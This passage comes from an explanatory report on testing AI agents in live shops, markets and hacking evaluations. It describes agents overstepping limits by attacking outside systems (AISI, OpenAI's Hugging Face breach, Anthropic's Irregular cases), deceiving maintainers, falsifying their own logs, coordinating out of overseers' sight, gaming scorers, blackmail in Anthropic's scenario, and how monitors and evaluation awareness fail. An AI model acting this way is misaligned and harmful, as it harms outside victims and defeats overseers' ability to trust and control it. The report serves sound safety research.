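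Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs, the company behind it. Andon Labs does benefit from the publicity, but its founders reply that they use the shop to find out what an agent can't handle and to improve their benchmarks, and Vending-Bench 2 did draw on earlier live trials. The lack of a comparison is a more serious weakness, because many new shops lose money and nobody gave a human beginner the same budget and location.

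The agent at the Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in the same month was called Mona and ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff said they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

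Vending-Bench doesn't simulate a kitchen, so it wouldn't have caught either mistake. A simulator can penalise an agent for ignoring a fact about the premises only if its designer included that fact. But the comparison again involves different models, and the café also changed models. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

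In all four live businesses, people could correct more than they could reverse:

| Business | Model | What people could put right | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Discount codes still in use, the invented payment account | Cubes already sold at a loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Purchases awaiting a human check, the onion contract | Stock already given away |
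| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pay for a cancelled shift, a bad schedule | Days of trade lost while the shop was closed |
| Andon Café | Gemini, then GPT | The next order of ingredients | Spoiled food and emails already sent |

### Agents that trade for people

Two other experiments gave agents to buyers as well as sellers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which agents for fictional consumers deal with agents for fictional businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. Researchers can use the simulation to measure how much consumers and businesses gain and how easily agents can be manipulated.

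Economists measure the gain from a trade by comparing its price with what the item is worth to each side. If a buyer values a bicycle at *v*, the seller values it at *c* and they agree on a price *p*, then

buyer's gain = v − p, seller's gain = p − c, total gain = v − c.

The price cancels out of the total gain from a trade. A better negotiator can take a larger share, but the buyer and seller together gain more only if the right items reach the right buyers. In a simulation, researchers can know the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* exactly because they set them, but they have to ask real people, whose answers may be vague.

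Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with real people in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee was then given an agent that had a $100 budget and traded on Slack for a week without consulting them. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend such freedom outside an experiment. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

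Anthropic ran the market four times at once and honoured the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't learn which run was real until they had completed a survey about all four. Because Haiku took part only in runs that didn't count, Anthropic could measure the harm from a weaker agent without any participant suffering it. The company kept the comparison secret during the trial, so participants had agreed to let an agent trade for them but had not knowingly agreed to have the models compared.

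Haiku, the weaker model, cost its users money on paper. Opus users completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one pair of runs, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The $27 difference is a transfer between the two people, since the price didn't change what the bicycle was worth to either of them. The two missing deals, by contrast, may have been trades that would have benefited both sides.

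People didn't notice a difference in fairness between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. If customers can't tell when an agent has served them badly, a shop can't rely on complaints to find out, so its staff would have to check a sample of the refund agent's decisions against the policy.

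Instructions to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The test involved about seventy people over one week, which may be too few to reveal a small effect, and the participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues.

The two markets were designed for different purposes, so they overlap less than the vending machine experiments do. A simulated market is well suited to testing how agents cope with manipulation because researchers can add a dishonest business at will. Project Deal can't confirm or contradict findings about manipulation because Anthropic didn't make its market especially competitive. The price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena shows how much competition could matter. Still, some agents in Project Deal made things up without a reason to cheat. While arranging for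 a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog, one agent said it had replied slowly because it had been moving house.

When employees exchanged the goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that was easy to miss on screen. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but the short interview hadn't covered what he already had. Simulated consumers own only what a researcher gives them, so a simulation could record the same purchase as a success. The mistake was easy to repair because the seller was a colleague who could take the snowboard back.

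### Office tools and email

The practice of using a language model to imitate an agent's tools goes back to ToolEmu (2023). ToolEmu used this method to test risky tasks without first building the software for each one, and used a second model to judge whether the agent had acted safely. Later researchers kept the idea but tried to make the tools more realistic.

*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) criticises earlier tests for relying on simulated environments and unrealistic tools. It gives agents a working web browser, file system, command line and messaging platform, and more than 350 tasks in which they deal with several users over several exchanges. Some users are harmless and others try to misuse the agent. In the tasks that left room for unsafe behaviour, the seven models tested behaved unsafely between 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 73% (o3-mini) of the time. The researchers chose the tasks to cover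 eight kinds of risk, so these figures don't show how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary work.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) went further by connecting agents to real accounts. The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's devices, and let the agents talk to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. They also encouraged each agent to open a ProtonMail email account, though this took a lot of human help. The agents answered routine emails and were meant to refer suspicious ones to their owners. They had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator powers.

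The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so an agent's rules might have changed by the time it misbehaved. OpenAgentSafety measures how often a model fails at chosen tasks, but an incident from a live account can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had included in the tests.

The AI Village agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him. A test for abuse, leaked data or fraud would probably not have flagged the message, which became a problem because Pike didn't want it. A simulated recipient objects only if someone has written him that way, and benchmark designers are unlikely to think of including someone who would object to a thank-you email from an AI agent.

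Three of the business trials also show what can happen as an agent's emails begin to reach real people. In Vending-Bench, an agent with a failing business tried to contact the FBI, but the message reached no one. In Project Vend, Claudius tried to alert Anthropic's security team through a tool that couldn't send real emails. But at the Stockholm café, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A correction could identify the real sender, but the regulators would already have read the emails, and Mona had used the employees' names without their consent.

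In these cases, testers saw agents try to contact officials and security staff in error before anyone connected one to a regulator's inbox. If a shop's refund agent wrote to an imaginary bank during a simulated test, the shop would have good reason to block every address except the customer's before the live trial. The cases involved three different models in three different situations, so they don't show that agents have become more likely to write to the authorities.

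### Copying a live business into a simulation

In most of these comparisons, the model, the instructions and the date changed along with the setting. Project Deal avoided this problem by running the honoured market and its copies at the same time, with the same people's wishes and, in one of the copies, the same model throughout. Andon Labs is trying something similar for shops. According to ZenML, the company makes "digital clones" by copying the current state of a real business into a simulation, so testers can repeat the same situation many times.

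Suppose a shop's refund agent pays a customer who sent a forged receipt. Staff could copy the shop as it was just before the decision and run the case a hundred times. If the agent pays in 90 runs, the shop has found a consistent weakness. If it pays in three, the original payment was closer to bad luck. Staff could then change only the model, or only one sentence of the instructions, and run the case again. A simulated customer would have to supply any replies after the point of the copy, so this method works best for a single decision and becomes less reliable as the conversation continues.

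## What went wrong when test agents reached outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, agents under test at several AI companies and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against computer systems whose owners had no part in the tests. Most of the tests measured hacking skill. In such tests, testers give the agent an imitation network to break into, often with hidden data called a *flag* to retrieve as proof, and switch off the filters that normally stop a model from attacking anything.

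EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against confusing an agent breaking out of its sandbox with an agent going beyond its task. An agent can attack outside systems without breaking out if someone has left the sandbox connected to them.

### An open connection at AISI

In late July, AISI was comparing an old imitation network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, but AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider it soon enough as models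 improved.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

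Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Resetting the sandbox between runs can't remove messages posted on somebody else's website.

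AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had started three days earlier, but nobody was watching the test live. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The misbehavior was partly due to a mistake in the task, since some prompts wrongly led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI also stresses that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. This is true, but it is reassuring only about the safety of AISI's own computers.

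### A closed environment at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws. They installed the programs they needed from Artifactory, a software repository that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents had separate sandboxes but shared this repository, which could download software from the internet. OpenAI had assumed that the agents would use it only to install programs.

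Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. In a training run described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both problems, but the leaders who handled the later security incidents didn't understand their significance.

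On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

From 11 to 13 July, the test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the team didn't know whose model was responsible.

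Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys after the attack, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Stopping the June run wouldn't have removed the unknown flaw, but a fuller investigation at the time could have exposed the message board. The delay may also have affected the internal research model behind most of the July attack. That model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised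 communication had become more common over one of the training runs that produced it.

### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

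Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. However, they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

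About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents refused to take part on ethical grounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because the task didn't cover real companies, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO".

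Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously while it explored. That fits METR's account of the motive, but Hugging Face still had to treat the agents as intruders.

As at AISI, agents facing a task they couldn't complete caused much of the trouble. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

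(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

METR says that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, though a task that goes unsolved may still be possible. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. This is one more reason to keep logs where the agent can't reach them. METR's figures are approximate because the researchers had AI agents read most of the material, and those agents were often unreliable.

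### Networks that were supposed to be closed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company, had built the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

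In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company instead and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used access keys from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its target and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

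None of these attacks needed advanced methods. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't noticed them.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that it had overlooked in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

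Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the matching names. The company normally checks that a fictional name isn't already in use, but its check missed this little-known site. Models from several customers attacked the site, so the AI companies' separate announcements may partly describe attacks on the same victim. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The matching name therefore can't explain all three incidents, though the open connection can.

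In Meta's case, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, a company spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access. The model exploited a weakness in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. Meta said that this wasn't a sandbox escape, but it didn't name the affected company or explain the changes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Google also attributed an incident with one of its models to a misconfigured test environment that was connected to the internet.

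The refund agent's testers could make a similar mistake by inventing a customer whose email address belongs to a real person. They can avoid it by using addresses at example.com, which is reserved for examples, and by blocking mail to any other domain.

### More cases in the autumn

OpenAI kept finding outsiders its agents might have affected. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations, Tom's Guide reports. Some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and other people had to clean up the pages.

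On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions. The organisations learned about them from the AI companies. CERT-In didn't name those companies, so some of these cases may overlap with earlier disclosures.

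Five days later, agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. To see what the agents would do with an impossible task, Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a November report by BleepingComputer, describes about 40 agents looking for administrators' passwords and private scoring records. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

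Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. It recorded 487 messages in three hours. The researchers later moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy, found the real site and reconnected to it. After the other incidents that year, it was careless to combine an impossible task, an order to keep trying and an open connection to somebody else's website.

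### Slow discovery and the changes that followed

The three best-documented cases began with different assumptions.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended containment | Virtual machines protecting AISI's own systems | No direct internet access, and a shared internal service for software | A closed network in Irregular's tests |
| Failed assumption | The models would not use open internet access against real people | Agents would use the shared service only to install software | The network was closed |
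| Time to discovery | Up to three days | 12 days from renewed internet access to the link with Hugging Face | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, seven for the fourth |
| Who noticed first | AISI's security team | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it searched old transcripts |
| Effects that nobody could undo | Deceptive messages that people had already read | The copying of private code and data | Access to private data, and malicious code that had already run |
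| Changes to containment | Internet access only with a specific justification, and live monitoring | No shared software service in that environment, stronger isolation and monitoring of agents' reasoning | Live blocking of escape attempts, and security requirements for outside evaluators |

Victims can take compensating actions, such as replacing stolen access keys and rebuilding servers, but they cannot undo the exposure of private data and may not know how many copies exist. At OpenAI, for example, one agent copied rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one.

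Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have caught the Irregular cases. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of seeing even one. The incident was also usually hundreds of steps into the run. Ordinary security software doesn't help much, because in a hacking test nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack. It is easier to watch the network. In a test that is supposed to be closed, any successful connection to the internet is a reason to stop, whatever the agent is doing with it.

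OpenAI relies more on a second AI system that reads the agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already had such monitors but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model described the harm it had done. Testers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises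 an alarm.

### Were these only misconfigurations?

Irregular argues that the incident it describes is weak evidence about any particular model, because the real website lacked common protections and most advanced models could have broken into it. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it had "unintentionally" provided internet access. The internet access and missing protections explain how the models were able to attack the site, but not why they did.

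Anthropic first took a similar view and called its cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had some grounds, because its instructions were false and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. But after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had been too ready to accept the models' explanations. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

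To study this, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution and gave it to eight models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. A faulty network can't explain such large differences between models in the same scenario. The exact rates are less informative because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, in the harmful runs, the models described at least part of the situation as fake.

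A model's training and the setting it works in also affect how likely it is to attack outside systems. In Anthropic's simplified imitation of the Hugging Face incident, none of its ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

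"Misconfiguration" fairly describes how agents got online in Irregular's tests, but not in OpenAI's case, where the agents found their own way out, or in AISI's, where the connection was deliberate. It also doesn't explain why an agent that found itself online attacked someone. Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But a model that was reckless in a test may still be reckless when it works for a customer and needs a connection to do its job.

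### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular says internet access is sometimes critical in hacking tests, because real attackers use it. If testers remove it, they may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model and release it with weak safeguards. AISI gave a similar reason for its open connection. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh this realism against the risk.

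The argument for giving test agents internet access is strongest when a test requires something only the internet provides, such as recent information about a target. It is weaker for much of what testers have used the connection to do. For example, AISI's agents needed it to download tools, but staff could have chosen and installed those beforehand.

OpenAI's test environment was never fully disconnected, so its case doesn't show that disconnection fails. Agents got their software through a service that could reach the internet, and they eventually reached the internet too. It would be safer for staff to fill a software store before the test and then cut it off from everything outside. After the incident, OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment. Its agents had also found previously unknown flaws, so testers should assume that any single barrier may fail and put an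 independent one behind it.

Testers also need to check that a closed test network has no route to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular both had layers of security but hadn't verified every route before the runs began. Telling the agent that it has no internet access doesn't replace this check. If the statement is false, it may make things worse by giving the agent a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

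Tests that need some outside access can let an agent reach particular services without giving it the whole internet. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its hacking tests. Limited access still carries some risk, as Cowork's allowlist showed.

Testers can also learn a good deal without giving agents live access. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that included an imitation internet. It designed the test to reproduce what had happened at AISI and in its own cases, so agents had the chance to publish malicious software, attack outsiders' services and deceive the people who review code.

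In July, AISI learned about this kind of behaviour because an agent tried it on a real project, where a careful maintainer stopped it. In the simulation, Anthropic could let such attacks run and compare eight models without risking a stranger's software. The results can't show whether a real maintainer would have accepted the code, and an agent may act differently if it suspects that the project is fake. But Anthropic still found that even a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 33% of runs under those conditions. For measuring how often agents cause such harm, the realism of the open internet isn't worth the danger to other people.

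## Do agents behave the same when they think the consequences are not real?

An agent that handles refunds may treat customers differently if it suspects they are invented. Researchers call an agent's belief that it is being tested, correct or not, *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reported case to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a task, the model speculated that someone had inserted a piece of text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

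### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model can detect a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it. A model can also write "this might be a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports the claim in its title with evidence from openly available models.

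Awareness biases a result only if the agent acts differently because of it. Suppose that an agent takes a share *qₛ* of sandbox cases for tests, and a share *q_d* of real cases after its release. It does harm at a rate *h_T* when it thinks it is in a test and *h_R* when it thinks the situation is real. If nothing else differs, the harm rate in the sandbox minus the harm rate after release is

(qₛ − q_d) × (h_T − h_R).

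This is zero if the agent behaves the same whether or not it detects a test, however often it detects one. The formula doesn't include what the agent says about tests, although testers may use those statements to estimate *qₛ*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the refund agent believes 80% of sandbox cases and 15% of real ones are tests. It mistreats 2% of customers when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. The sandbox would show a rate of 3.6%, but the rate after release would be 8.8%. If the 2% and 10% were swapped, the sandbox would show 8.4% and the rate after release would be 3.2%.

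An agent that thinks it is in a test might behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it expects nobody to get hurt. In a test of skill, it might deliberately do poorly to seem less capable, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. A shop could release a bad agent that behaved well only in tests, or reject a good one that behaved badly only in tests.

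### How well can models recognise a test?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

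Li and colleagues updated the method in September 2026 with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read each transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from. A model's score for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

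These scores depend on choices that have little to do with awareness. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues selected them separately for each model. They also found that every model rated real transcripts from Claude as more natural than those from GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A ranking could therefore change if researchers collected their examples of real use from a different company's model.

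An AUROC of 0.89 wouldn't make an agent's suspicions reliable in ordinary work, where tests are rare. Suppose one case in a hundred is a test and the agent flags 80% of tests and 15% of real cases, as in the earlier example. Only about 5% of the cases it flags would be tests. In a sandbox, every case is a test, so the agent would be right whenever it was suspicious.

Li and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the situation was a test or real, but an agent halfway through a list of refunds may never ask itself that. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In all six models examined, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This suggests that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the models may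 not use it, and the probe might be responding to the format of the prompts.

Researchers can also count how often models mention a test, but they have to decide which remarks to include. *Value Leakage* (2026) grades such remarks from vague to confident and includes comments about being in a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario". *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) separates agents that suspect someone constructed the situation from agents that notice only that the software is simulated. Of its 350 agents, 90 (26%) suspected a constructed situation and another 38 noticed only the simulated software. Counting both groups would raise the figure to 37%.

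### What gives a sandbox away

In Taraz and colleagues' test, agents worked in a simulated company's Slack workspace. Some noticed that the clock moved forward with each tool call. Others found an odd detail, such as a message with the wrong author, and attributed it to the person who wrote the scenario.

Evidence that is too convenient can also make a scenario look like a test. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, an agent reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down at five o'clock. The people who might overrule him are out of reach, and colleagues have already failed to change his mind. Anthropic deliberately removed the alternatives so that blackmail would seem to be the agent's only way to protect its goals. It also revised the scenario repeatedly to make its own models more likely to misbehave.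 Few real inboxes would give an agent a reason to blackmail someone, the information to do it and a deadline, while leaving it so few other options.

A copy of the shop could have subtler faults, such as customers who all joined on the same day or no record of any earlier complaint. Safety measures can also be clues. Addresses at example.com prevent the agent from emailing a stranger, but they also reveal that the customers are invented. The shop could avoid both problems by registering an ordinary-looking domain and keeping all its mail inside the sandbox.

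The confined agent identified AISI and its operator from details left in its environment. Testers can't solve this problem just by removing such details, because an environment without them can itself look like a test, according to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

Real systems also have odd details, which an agent can mistake for signs of a simulation. Before the internal research model broke into an unrelated company during one of Anthropic's tests, it tried to work out whether its internet connection was real. The connection was real, but the model noticed that a well-known public file store was missing and that one reply had come back implausibly fast, and took both as signs of a simulation.

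### Does suspicion go with better behaviour?

In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said it was in a test 65% of the time and in a real deployment 21% of the time, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it said were real and 6.5% of those it said were tests.

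Those figures correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324. Combining the two groups gives a blackmail rate of about 19%, much lower than the rate among runs the model called real. Anthropic therefore suggests that its measurements may underestimate how badly a model would behave in a less artificial situation.

The comparison doesn't show that belief caused the difference. Anthropic didn't choose which runs the model would call real, and whatever led the model to that answer may also have led it towards blackmail. The answer may not be an honest report of the model's reasoning. Asking the question may also have had an effect. Without it, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when threatened only with replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. Both figures are well above 55.1%. Anthropic thinks that models may assume a situation is real unless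 someone raises the issue.

*Trilemma* (November 2026) found no such pattern. Its agents had to divide work among a small team on behalf of the employees. Two of them learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who had harassed them. The agents had instructions to keep such things confidential, but another agent kept asking for the real reason. Most of them gave a false or misleading one.

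Among the agents that had to keep this secret, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test deceived the others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Most of that small gap comes from which models were in each group. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 31 of the 41 suspicious agents. One deceived somewhat more often when suspicious and the other somewhat less often, but each had only four or five unsuspicious agents for comparison. Taraz and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

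The results of the two experiments may differ because a suspicious agent tries to do what it thinks the testers want. Blackmail is obviously the wrong answer to a test of ethics, but in *Trilemma* it was less clear what the testers wanted. One agent wrote that the test "probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly", and a misleading excuse would have helped it hide that reason. If this explanation is right, no single correction would work for every sandbox, because the direction of the bias depends on what the agent thinks is being tested.

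### Changing the belief to see what happens

Developers now report stated awareness in their *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model's mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This rise is a reason to doubt the test results, but it doesn't show whether the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and keep everything else the same.

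One method is *steering*, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern in the model's internal activity while it works. Li and colleagues cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem, by Hua and colleagues and by Anthropic in which steering patterns linked to test awareness changed the model's safety-related behaviour. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the blackmail comparison because the researchers chose which runs to alter. However, the same pattern may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested, so the altered model may not behave like the one customers would use.

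Researchers can also take the record of a run, change a line so that the surroundings look more real or more fake, and let the model continue from there many times. Anthropic used this method to investigate its 2026 incidents, in which the models wrongly described real systems as part of a test.

### When a real system is taken for a fake one

The case of Mythos 5, which published malicious code in a public software library, shows why Anthropic stopped relying on its models' stated beliefs. When the library's website checked that it was dealing with a human, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the run to fresh copies of the same model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model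 had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions during the run.

The agent's answers also varied with when it was asked and whether it was told its reply was private. Researchers paused the record of the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this up to 88% of the time soon after it decided to publish the software, but close to 0% of the time later in the run. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told the reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

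The edited records show what did change the models' behaviour:

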